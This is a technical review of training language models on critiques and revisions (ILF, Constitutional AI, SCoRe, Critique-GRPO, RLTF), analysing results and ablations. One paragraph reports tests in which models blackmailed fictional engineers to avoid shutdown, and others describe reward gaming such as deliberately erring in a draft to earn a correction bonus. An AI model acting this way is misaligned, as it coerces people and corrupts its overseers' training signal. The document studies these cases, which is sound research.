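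OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that model, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the base version of GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% after fine-tuning on human summaries, 27.3% after fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts and 22.5% for the model that wrote the drafts. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead over fine-tuning on human summaries could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts also achieved more than half of the 8.8-point gain over the drafting model. Generating 64 summaries and picking one with a separate reward model raised the win rate to 50.8%, but that method requires extra computation each time someone uses the model.

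The critiques affected the revisions. Raters preferred revisions to drafts 59.4% of the time when the reviser had no critique, 63.9% when it had one, and 69.1% after selection. But only 57.4% of the selected revisions fixed the main flaw identified in the critique.

### Seventy-eight programs

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applied ILF to short Python programs, using unit tests in place of the uncertain selector. The 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed all 30 attempts at 321 of 974 tasks. People wrote critiques of failed programs, and a second copy of the model learned from 44 human-written repairs how to revise programs. Given critiques for 128 other tasks, this copy produced at least one passing program for 78 of them.

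Fine-tuning on those 78 programs raised the share of test tasks that the model solved in one attempt from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on human-written repairs for the same tasks gave 33%, and using the dataset's own reference solutions gave 22%, which is worse than no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were less like the model's usual output, since more of them contained code to which it assigned very low probability. If so, revisions have an advantage, because they can be correct while staying close to what the model already writes. The test set had only 100 tasks, so the difference between 36% and 33% is weak evidence that the 78 programs were better training data than the human-written repairs.

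When OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the revisions, the result was 25% at best. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) examined 50 of its critiques in the first version of the study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. In 14% of cases InstructGPT found nothing to correct in a failed program, and another 8% of its critiques were irrelevant. Its revisions were often correct anyway, so bad critiques may not explain the whole drop.

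The other 50 tasks contributed nothing to training. In policy-gradient terms, ILF gives the selected revision an advantage of 1 and everything else an advantage of 0. This prevents the runaway negative updates described in the previous section, but the policy also learns nothing from mistakes that remain after a critique.

### Constitutional AI: revision before reinforcement learning

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human critic. They gave a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. The model criticised each reply according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and then rewrote the reply. Four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on all of these revisions, mixed with about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers.

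Reinforcement learning came afterwards and used no revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. A preference model learned to predict these choices, and its scores served as part of the reward. The policy wrote every answer with no critique in the prompt, so the mismatch between prompts never arose. The earlier training on revisions gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, because there are few harmless replies to reinforce when the policy almost never writes one.

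Crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model whose revisions it had imitated, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. After the reinforcement learning stage, it was less harmful than both. The revisions' harmlessness scores rose over successive rounds, but their helpfulness scores fell.

The critiques themselves contributed little. In the largest models, revisions written without a critique scored almost as well, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. But in the mathematics experiment with Critique-GRPO, most of the improvement came from the content of the critiques. This is probably because a model asked to remove harmful content can usually see what to remove, whereas much of the work in correcting a mathematics solution is finding the error.

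Tayal and colleagues classify Constitutional AI as a method that generates answers and filters them by how well they follow principles. Bai and colleagues describe no such filter for the supervised stage. That stage trains the model on revisions from every round, so the model also learns to imitate any revisions that are still harmful.

Tayal and colleagues report that some later methods include the critique in the training prompt, which teaches the model how criticism leads to correction but may also teach it to follow bad criticism. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), a model learns to imitate its own critiques, which are first checked against known answers. Fine-tuning on revisions is also a baseline for Critique-GRPO, and Song and colleagues treat keeping only the correct revisions as a special case of their method.

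### Why recorded corrections did not teach correction

The other approach lets the model see its draft and aims to make the second answer better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version with no real critic. After each draft, the model receives the same instruction to correct any error there might be, so it has to work out for itself whether the draft is wrong.

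They first tried fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded pairs of answers to mathematics problems. Some pairs were corrections the model had made. Others were artificial, combining a wrong answer with an independent correct one. The table gives percentages of all test problems, and its final row shows their reinforcement learning method, SCoRe.

| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
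|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections, plus pairs of correct answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial corrections, plus pairs of correct answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Training only on real corrections taught the model to change answers but not when to change them. Adding pairs in which both answers were correct prevented most of the harmful changes but also made the model cautious. With artificial pairs, it stopped making corrections altogether.

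One of the two causes that Kumar and colleagues identify is a mismatch between the recorded drafts and the drafts the model writes after training. As fine-tuning on artificial pairs continued, the model got better at correcting the recorded drafts and worse at correcting its own new ones. This is also an off-policy problem, but here the off-policy text is the draft in the revision prompt.

The other cause is collapse, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it. Training on fresh samples does not prevent this. When Kumar and colleagues used on-policy reinforcement learning to reward the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a correct answer written twice receives the same reward as a successful correction, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

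### SCoRe's two stages

The first stage of SCoRe closes off the easy solution by holding the draft in place. With $y_0$ as the draft and $y_1$ as the revision, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y_1) - \beta_2\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta_2$ is large. The penalty applies to the first answer, so the policy can gain reward only by revising better.

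The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0))$ to the reward for the revision. The total is

$$(1-\alpha)\,R(x,y_0) + (1+\alpha)\,R(x,y_1)$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong draft, 2 for giving two correct answers, and −1 for changing a correct draft to a wrong answer. The draft's reward is already fixed when the model revises, so the bonus does not change which revision is best. It gives the revision's reward more weight relative to the draft's reward and the KL penalty.

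Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, which makes the coefficient on the draft's reward negative. If the training algorithm credits the draft with the total reward, a policy could earn more by making a mistake in the draft and then fixing it. This doesn't appear to have happened in the mathematics results, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. The bonus raised second-answer accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4%, and leaving out the first stage lowered it to 61.4%.

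SCoRe's main result was a 15.6-point improvement in the change in accuracy from the first answer to the second, which went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. However, the trained model also had fewer wrong first answers to correct, and the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On the HumanEval programming tasks, an older Gemini model trained with SCoRe improved more at correcting wrong answers. The share of all answers it changed from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and its second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

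First answers benefited less. On HumanEval, their accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems. In mathematics it rose to 60.0%, but ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8%, so the ordinary method is slightly better for someone who wants one answer per question. SCoRe's 64.4% requires a second answer every time.

Generating that second answer can still be a good use of computation, although it is not internalisation. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts added 7.4 points of accuracy, while using half the budget to correct the other half added 10.5 points.

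### Real critiques, same gap

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, replaced the fixed instruction with specific criticism. A teacher model sees the correct solution and gives hints without revealing it, and the student earns a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within a set number of turns. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. In tests with existing models, automatic checks flagged a revealed solution in 0.3% of cases.

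They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics and tested it with a teacher on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistics problems. It averaged 38.9%, compared with 31.9% for both the untrained model and one trained on single answers, so learning to use criticism carried over to new subjects. In a separate experiment with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, however, supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning matched the method's gains on first answers, and the method did better only in later turns.

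Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's critiques without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise and correct its own work, and it did better this way than with a teacher that could see the solution. It no longer needs an outside critic at test time, but it still needs the extra turns. Klissarov and colleagues leave open how to turn what a model learns within a conversation into lasting knowledge.

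A model can also get better at producing answers without learning to judge them reliably. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), reinforcement learning on critiques improved the programs a model wrote, but the model still could not reliably judge its own finished programs, even with 64 critiques of each. Better revision is therefore weak evidence of better first answers, and a study of internalisation has to measure first answers separately.

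### What laboratories have disclosed

Little is public about whether companies train their released models on revisions. SCoRe and its successor used Google's Gemini models, but the published experiments do not show whether Google used either method to train a released model.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude critiques and revises its own responses during training. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same day, is less specific. It says that Claude writes responses in line with its values and ranks possible responses, that Anthropic uses both as training data, and that the company's approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023. Revision could be part of this process, but Claude could produce both kinds of data without it.

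Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses training data meant to prevent harmful behaviour by AI agents, following up on tests in which models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. According to CalcSnippets (2026), a secondary source, one intervention lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while rewriting the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics lowered it to 3%. If those figures are right, they support imitating improved answers, although adding the same kind of reasoning to every response is different from correcting each draft using its own critique.

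The most specific disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. While training its Composer 2.5 model with reinforcement learning, the company inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a bad tool call. It then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities that the model assigns to each token with the hint. The hint acts as a critique that affects the update, but no revised answer is used, because the tokens come from the model's own attempt without the hint.

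## Critique-GRPO, which gives more weight to unfamiliar revisions

Unlike Cursor's hints, Critique-GRPO puts a revised answer into the update and trains the policy on it under the original prompt, alongside the policy's own drafts. The method first appeared in *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), and a revised version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Both versions report the same main scores, but they describe the algorithm differently, in ways that change what happens to failed revisions.

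### One training step

In the 2026 version, training on a question goes as follows.

1. The policy writes seven drafts, and a verifier scores each one 1 or 0.
2. If every draft fails, a critic (GPT-4o in the main experiments) writes a critique of each. Whenever the critic's verdict disagrees with the verifier, it has to try again, so every critique that reaches the policy has the right verdict.
3. The policy revises each draft with the critique in view, and the verifier scores the revisions.
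4. The algorithm keeps $k$ revisions and takes correct ones first. In the main experiments, $k = 1$.
5. Drafts and kept revisions form one group. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, so a single correct revision gets +0.875 and each of the seven drafts −0.125.
6. The policy's weights change, with no KL penalty to hold them near the original model. A shaping function sets how much each token of the revision counts.

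In the 2025 version, the policy revises every draft, including correct ones. The pseudocode in the appendix of the 2026 version still follows this rule, so it is unclear which rule produced the published scores.

Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of drafts to revisions from 1:1 to 7:1, and 7:1 worked best. With a larger share of revisions, entropy (a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens) rose suddenly late in training and performance fell. Their explanation is that the drafts act as an anchor when the revision makes up only an eighth of the update. But the objective in the 2025 version averages drafts and revisions separately, which gives a single revision as much weight as all seven drafts.

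### The shaping function

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the function as part of LUFFY, a method for learning from a stronger model's solutions. LUFFY adds one worked solution by DeepSeek-R1 to seven drafts by the policy. An exact importance weight would divide the policy's probability for each token, $\pi$, by DeepSeek-R1's. Yan and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1, so the weight is $\pi$. This lets them use existing solutions and avoids the problem that the two models divide text into tokens differently.

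Under this linear weight, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts for a ninetieth as much as one with a probability of 0.9. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then stalled, ending level with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues found that the policy was mostly reinforcing tokens it already favoured, and they replaced $\pi$ with

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

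Critique-GRPO uses the same function and the same $\gamma$. For a revision, $\pi$ is the token's probability given the original prompt and the preceding words of the revision. The weight on the usual gradient follows from the quotient rule and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla_\theta f(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \pi = \frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi$$

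| Token's probability $\pi$ | No weight | Linear weight | Shaped weight | Shaped ÷ linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Compared with the linear weight, the function amplifies unfamiliar tokens, those with a probability below about 0.22, and shrinks the rest. Compared with no weight, it shrinks every token's gradient at least fourfold. It does not favour the rarest tokens, because the weight peaks at $\pi = \gamma$ and falls to about 0.01 for a token with a probability of one in a thousand. Changing $\gamma$ moves the peak but leaves its height at 0.25. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports a rerun of LUFFY that also used $\gamma = 0.1$, after trials of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

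In the counting problem, the policy subtracts the 16 with probability 0.02 when given only the question and 0.9 after the critique. The exact token weight would be 0.022. The shaped weight is 0.139, about six times as large, while omitting the weight would give 1. Once training raises the step's probability from the question alone past 0.1, the shaped weight starts to fall, so tokens that the policy has mastered gradually have less effect on the update.

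The formula doesn't include the token's probability under the revision prompt. It can therefore give the same weight to a correct step that the policy rarely takes and to an apology for an earlier mistake, since both are unlikely without the critique.

There is fairly good evidence that the approach works for LUFFY. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. When Yan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on hard questions, the ordinary method's reward collapsed to zero while LUFFY's kept rising. But LUFFY learns from solutions written by a much stronger model, so its success doesn't show that a policy can learn as much from its own revisions.

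### Failed revisions

The formulas do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the shaping function also penalises unfamiliar failures strongly. The 2026 version applies PPO's clipped minimum to each token of a revision, with $f$ in place of the probability ratio. Their list of settings omits $\epsilon$, but at the usual value of 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2. Since $f$ never exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, this limit has no effect, and correct revisions always keep their gradient.

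When the advantage is negative, clipping removes the gradient wherever $f$ is below 0.8, which happens when $\pi$ is below 0.4. The penalty therefore applies only to familiar tokens. This is probably safer than the strong penalty the paper describes, because training a policy to lower the probability of text it would never write can badly damage the policy.

The penalty never applies in the main setting of the 2026 version. Revisions enter a group only when every draft has scored 0, so a single failed revision also has an advantage of 0. A negative advantage is possible if the policy revises every draft. For example, if three of the seven drafts are correct but none of the revisions is, the chosen revision gets an advantage of −0.375. The 2025 version allows this case and has no clipping, but its shaping function still limits the penalty somewhat. The weight for very rare tokens is close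 to $10\pi$, so the penalty has less effect as a token's probability approaches zero.

### Three kinds of critique

Zhang and colleagues ran the earlier repair test on two more models. In this test, a trained model revises its answers to questions it has failed four times. Besides step-by-step critiques and bare verdicts that the draft is wrong, they tried verdicts that also give the known answer. The last three columns show the percentage of these questions for which at least one revision was correct.

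| Model | Questions with four failures (%) | Bare verdict | Verdict and answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.07 | 7.05 | 6.88 | 55.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18 | 11.21 | 12.23 | 66.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 20.00 |

Step-by-step critiques worked best, even though GPT-4o produced a valid one for only 50% to 66% of the failed drafts. Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If a solution has ten steps with five options each, there are about 9.8 million possible solutions, and being told only that a solution is wrong rules out just that one. A critique that correctly locates the first error lets the policy fix one step at a time, which takes at most about 50 attempts. Real critics misplace errors and real revisions change more than one step, so the calculation is a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

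Some of the benefit may come from critiques that reveal the answer. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, a problem about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o points out the mistake, outlines a correct method, and states that the final answer is 7/25. A revision could copy 7/25 at the end of faulty reasoning and still receive the full reward.

Copying the answer can't by itself explain the results, because models that received only the verdict and the answer rarely produced a correct revision. But a model given both part of the method and the final answer could force its reasoning to reach that answer. Deleting the final answers from the step-by-step critiques would show how much of the 55% depends on them.

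### Main results

The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and three in science and general reasoning. Refinement FT is supervised fine-tuning on correct revisions, much like the imitation methods in the previous section. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. It is a fairer comparison than GRPO because Critique-GRPO also omits both divisions.

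| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.04 | 53.23 |
| Refinement FT | 35.21 | 59.45 |
| GRPO | 41.18 | 63.75 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.66 | 64.46 |
| Critique-GRPO, bare verdict | 44.62 | 66.03 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and answer | 45.30 | 66.29 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.08 | 68.26 |

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 15.0 to 21.6 points on Qwen models and 7.3 on Llama 3.2 3B in the abstract of the 2026 version. The Qwen figures compare the method with untrained models. The table shows smaller gains of 4.4 and 3.8 points over Dr. GRPO. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the method scored 77.60, against 73.68 for GRPO.

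Critique-GRPO beats Refinement FT by 11.9 and 8.8 points, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that revisions are more useful when the policy generates them during training than when it imitates a fixed set. But Dr. GRPO, which uses no revisions, still beats Refinement FT by 7.5 and 5.0 points, so reinforcement learning alone can produce more than half of each gain. A fairer test would use reinforcement learning in both cases and compare revisions generated during training with stored ones.

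Richer critiques help, but by less than the repair rates would suggest. On Qwen2.5-7B, a bare verdict repairs an eighth as many questions as a step-by-step critique, yet it improves on Dr. GRPO by 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the step-by-step critique. More detail eventually stops helping. The bare verdict is 7 tokens long, the verdict with the answer is 15, and the step-by-step critiques averaged about 683. When Zhang and colleagues asked for longer critiques of about 2,079 tokens, accuracy fell from 47.08 to 46.00. They suspect that the policy has trouble finding the important points in a long critique, although a one-point difference could also be noise.

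Critique-GRPO added little training time because the system generates text in parallel with other work. Training took 245 GPU-hours on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 240 for GRPO, and 315 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 296. These figures exclude the computation OpenAI's servers used to produce GPT-4o's critiques.

It is harder to judge whether a policy's own revisions can replace an expert's solutions. LUFFY and Critique-GRPO both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on the seven benchmarks they share, LUFFY averaged 52.9% and Critique-GRPO 51.0%. But LUFFY used about 45,000 training questions and Critique-GRPO only 4,000, and they tested their models under different sampling settings.

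### Most of the gain came from the shaping function

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.18 | |
| No KL penalty | 42.66 | +1.48 |
| Revisions added | 43.26 | +0.60 |
| Correct revisions chosen first | 43.95 | +0.69 |
| Shaping function | 47.08 | +3.13 |

Adding revisions alone raised the score by 0.6 points. Removing the KL penalty, which has nothing to do with critiques, apparently raised it by more than twice as much. The score for that step is identical to Dr. GRPO's, so the step may include Dr. GRPO's other changes. The shaping function accounts for more than half of the total gain of 5.9 points.

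The revisions still matter, since the shaping function has nothing to act on without them. Zhang and colleagues define "no shaping" as the linear weight $f(\pi) = \pi$, which would give the subtraction in the counting problem a weight of only 0.02. The revisions may have contributed so little because this linear weight suppressed their most useful tokens. The ablation does not show whether the shaping function is better than no weight at all.

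In the 2025 version, the policy trained with GRPO still failed all four attempts on 25.85% of its training questions. Critique-GRPO is designed to help the policy solve such questions, and without shaping it reduced the share to 16.83%. With shaping, the share rose to 32.63%, higher than with GRPO, even though this version had the best benchmark scores.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that shaping raises the probability of unfamiliar tokens, which encourages exploration but hurts performance on the training questions. Their use of greedy decoding on the benchmarks, where the policy always writes its most likely next token, may also have contributed. A policy with high entropy can do well with greedy decoding and still make more mistakes when it samples its answers. Either way, the improvement on the benchmarks can't come simply from learning to solve more of the hardest training questions.

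### Seven problems

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, whatever its size. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.42 points if it is on AIME and 0.31 points if it is on AMC.

On AMC 2023, adding the shaping function raised accuracy from 45.0% to 62.5%, which is seven more problems solved. These account for 2.2 points of the 3.1-point average gain credited to shaping, and one more AIME problem accounts for another 0.4. Over the other six benchmarks, shaping raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, though on one of them, Minerva, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 36.8%.

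The main comparison has the same weakness. Without AIME and AMC, the lead over Dr. GRPO shrinks from 4.4 to 1.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.8 to 1.7 on Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues report results over three runs, but every AIME and AMC score in their tables corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. The runs therefore look like repeats of the same greedy test, which would not measure how much results vary between training runs. Yan and colleagues more carefully averaged 32 sampled answers per problem on the same benchmarks, although that cannot make up for the small number of problems.

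Three other groups have since rerun Critique-GRPO as a baseline for their own methods, ICRL, MulFeRL and PEGRL. ICRL gives less weight to words that depend on the critique, while MulFeRL and PEGRL train with the critique still in the prompt.

### Self-critique and inverted critiques

When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques, it scored 68.13, almost the same as the 68.26 it reached with GPT-4o's. But the self-critic could see the known answer to each question, so this result doesn't show that a policy can teach itself without it. When the model had no access to the answer and its own verdicts also served as the rewards, it scored 66.09, still above Dr. GRPO's 64.46 and nearly identical to the 66.03 from feedback that gave only a verdict. Both the critiques and the rewards changed in this test, so the two-point drop could come from worse critiques or from wrong rewards.

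The sampled tests of self-critique are more reassuring than the greedy ones. On AIME 2024, the model did better than GRPO whether it had one attempt per problem or as many as 256. The 16.7-point gain reported in the abstract is the result with one attempt. With greedy decoding, the gain was 10 points, or three problems.

A different model can also write the revisions. Zhang and colleagues had the weaker Qwen3-8B-Base write them, using verdicts and known answers as critiques. Qwen3-8B scored 65.55 after training on these revisions, compared with 66.29 when it revised its own drafts with the same kind of critique. Entropy was higher with the weaker model's revisions than with self-critique, so more varied output did not by itself mean better learning.

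Qwen3-8B's results also fit poorly with the rule that the policy revises only after every draft fails. After GRPO training, the model failed all four attempts on 150 of the 4,000 training questions (3.75%). Step-by-step critiques led to a correct revision for 30 of those (20%). More questions would have qualified for revision earlier in training, but the number still seems small for a gain of 3.8 points.

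To check that the policy was responding to the content of the critiques, Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions. Entropy rose sharply and performance fell, though they give no scores. This shows that misleading critiques do harm, which is weaker than showing that accurate ones help. Comparing accurate critiques with irrelevant text of the same length would test the benefit more directly.

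The explosion is also hard to explain if the policy revises only when every draft has failed. Inverted critiques would then label wrong drafts correct, and most revisions would presumably repeat the mistake. With every reward in the group at 0, every advantage would also be 0, and nothing would destabilise training. If the policy revised every draft, however, inverted critiques could also turn correct drafts into wrong revisions with negative advantages. The inverted-critique result therefore fits the 2025 description of the algorithm better than the 2026 one.

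## RLTF, which leaves the revisions uncorrected

Critique-GRPO changes how much each token of a revision counts. Song and colleagues apply no such weight. Their method, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), treats a revision as if it were an ordinary answer to the original prompt, and only rewards decide how strongly the policy copies it. The aim is to maximise the single-turn objective, which is the average reward of first answers:

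$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

RLTF has two variants. RLTF-SD (self-distillation) trains the policy on its own revisions, and RLTF-FM (feedback modelling) trains it to predict the critique.

### One RLTF-SD update

For each prompt, the policy writes eight drafts, which go through the usual loop of critique, revision and scoring. In most experiments the exchange ends as soon as a draft is correct, so only failed drafts get a revision. Each revision $y_1$ then contributes

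$$\big(R(x,y_1) - b_0\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

to the update, where $b_0$ is the mean reward of the drafts.

The full update also contains two ordinary reinforcement learning terms. One trains the drafts and gives them some credit if their revisions succeed. The other trains the revisions under the revision prompt, which makes the model better at revising. Some of the gain in first answers could come from these terms, so Song and colleagues run them without the distillation term as a control.

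To keep apologies and references to the critique out of the training text, RLTF prompts the policy for a fresh solution that mentions neither the critique nor the earlier attempt. This cleans up the wording, but the reasoning can still have gaps. In one example from the paper, the policy must use five islanders' statements to work out which of them always lie. The critic points out a circular assumption in the draft and suggests testing cases. Over the 14 steps of the revision, the policy writes that it will look for contradictions, but it tests no case before giving the correct answer. The revision earns the full reward, so training makes both the empty reasoning and the answer more likely.

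### Which average to subtract

GRPO would normally subtract the mean reward of the revisions themselves. This fails when the critic is good. If each revision succeeds with probability $p_1$, all $N$ revisions get the same reward with probability $p_1^N + (1-p_1)^N$, so every advantage is zero. With eight revisions, this happens in about 66% of groups at a 95% success rate and 92% at a 99% success rate. The policy then learns almost nothing from revisions that are almost always right, even if its first answers are still wrong.

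Using the mean of the drafts as the baseline avoids this problem. The table compares the two baselines for groups of eight drafts in which the policy revises only the ones that fail.

| Correct drafts | Correct revisions | Advantages with revision mean (correct / failed) | Advantages with draft mean (correct / failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 / – | +1 / – |
| 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +1 / 0 |
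| 4 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 0 / – | +0.5 / – |
| 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 of 1 | 0 / – | +0.125 / – |

The second row shows another advantage of the draft mean, which is that it gives no weight to the one failure. The revision mean puts as much total weight on pushing down that failure as on copying the seven successes, and such negative updates can do damage without importance weights.

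Song and colleagues prove that, with exact importance weights, subtracting the draft mean leaves the average gradient unchanged. Subtracting the revision mean multiplies it by $1 - 1/N$, or 7/8 for eight revisions, because each revision's own reward is included in that mean. A slightly larger step size makes up for this. In theory, then, the two baselines give average gradients that point in the same direction, but they differ in how often a group gives no signal.

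RLTF-SD drops the weights, however, and without them the baselines have different aims. Write $g$ for $\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$ and $p_0$ for the success rate of drafts. If the baseline is close to $p_0$, the average update from revisions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - p_0)\,g\big] = \text{Cov}(R, g) + (p_1 - p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[g]$$

Subtracting $p_1$ instead would leave only the first term, which favours correct revisions over failed ones. The second term makes all revisions more likely, in proportion to how far they outperform drafts. With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.95$, the second term's coefficient is 0.9, while the first term is small because nearly all revisions get the same reward. Subtracting the draft mean therefore turns RLTF-SD into imitation whose strength depends on how much the critique helps, and the unbiasedness proof doesn't cover this version.

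A third option is to subtract the reward of the draft that the policy revised. Song and colleagues show that this is usually noisier than subtracting the draft mean. If half of all drafts succeed, the policy revises every draft, and revisions succeed 95% of the time regardless of the draft, the variance of the advantage is about 0.30, compared with 0.08 for the draft mean. If the policy revises only failed drafts, the subtracted reward is always 0, and the method becomes rejection sampling, which trains only on correct revisions.

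### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

The policy in these experiments is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the critic is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The critic receives the problem and the draft, writes a critique of up to 200 words, and ends with a verdict. The table gives the percentage of first answers that are correct, with no critique at test time.

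| Test (training questions) | Untrained | GRPO, single answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

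Knights and Knaves is the puzzle about liars. In Shortest Path, the policy must find a route through a small grid or report that none exists. Song and colleagues observed that GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. If the final GRPO model still did so, its 38.5% is the share of test grids with no route. Critiques identified moves the policy had overlooked, and it stopped answering "infeasible" every time. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid of ones and zeros, the critiques helped but the distillation term was hardly needed, because the control with only the ordinary two-turn terms reached 95.0%.

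In mathematics, RLTF-SD beats single-answer GRPO by 2.2 and 4.0 points on MATH500. Its largest gain on AIME, 3.0 points, equals less than one of the 30 problems. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to the test sets. The same program generates the training and test puzzles, but the mathematics tests come from different sources than the training questions.

The results for second answers suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Before training, a critique raised accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%. On Shortest Path it made no difference, and on Knights and Knaves it raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 11.9%. The method achieved its largest gains on these two puzzles, where critiques initially helped least. The policy probably had to learn to use critiques there before its revisions could improve its first answers, which would make the ordinary training on revisions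 essential to the method.

The reverse happened in mathematics, where the policy could already use critiques but internalised little of their benefit. After training with RLTF-SD on the DAPO questions, a critique still raised MATH500 accuracy by 17.7 points, from 54.8% to 72.5%, compared with 20.7 points before training.

In the comparison with GRPO, RLTF also gets help from a much stronger model, the critic Qwen3-235B. The critic's prompt doesn't include the known answer, but a model this large can often work it out. In a printed mathematics example, the critique corrects an addition and so states the final answer, 56,841. In a Shortest Path example, the critique lists every cell on the route. Some of the gain could therefore come from Qwen3-235B's solutions, passed on through the critiques. Fine-tuning the policy directly on solutions written by Qwen3-235B would be a useful control.

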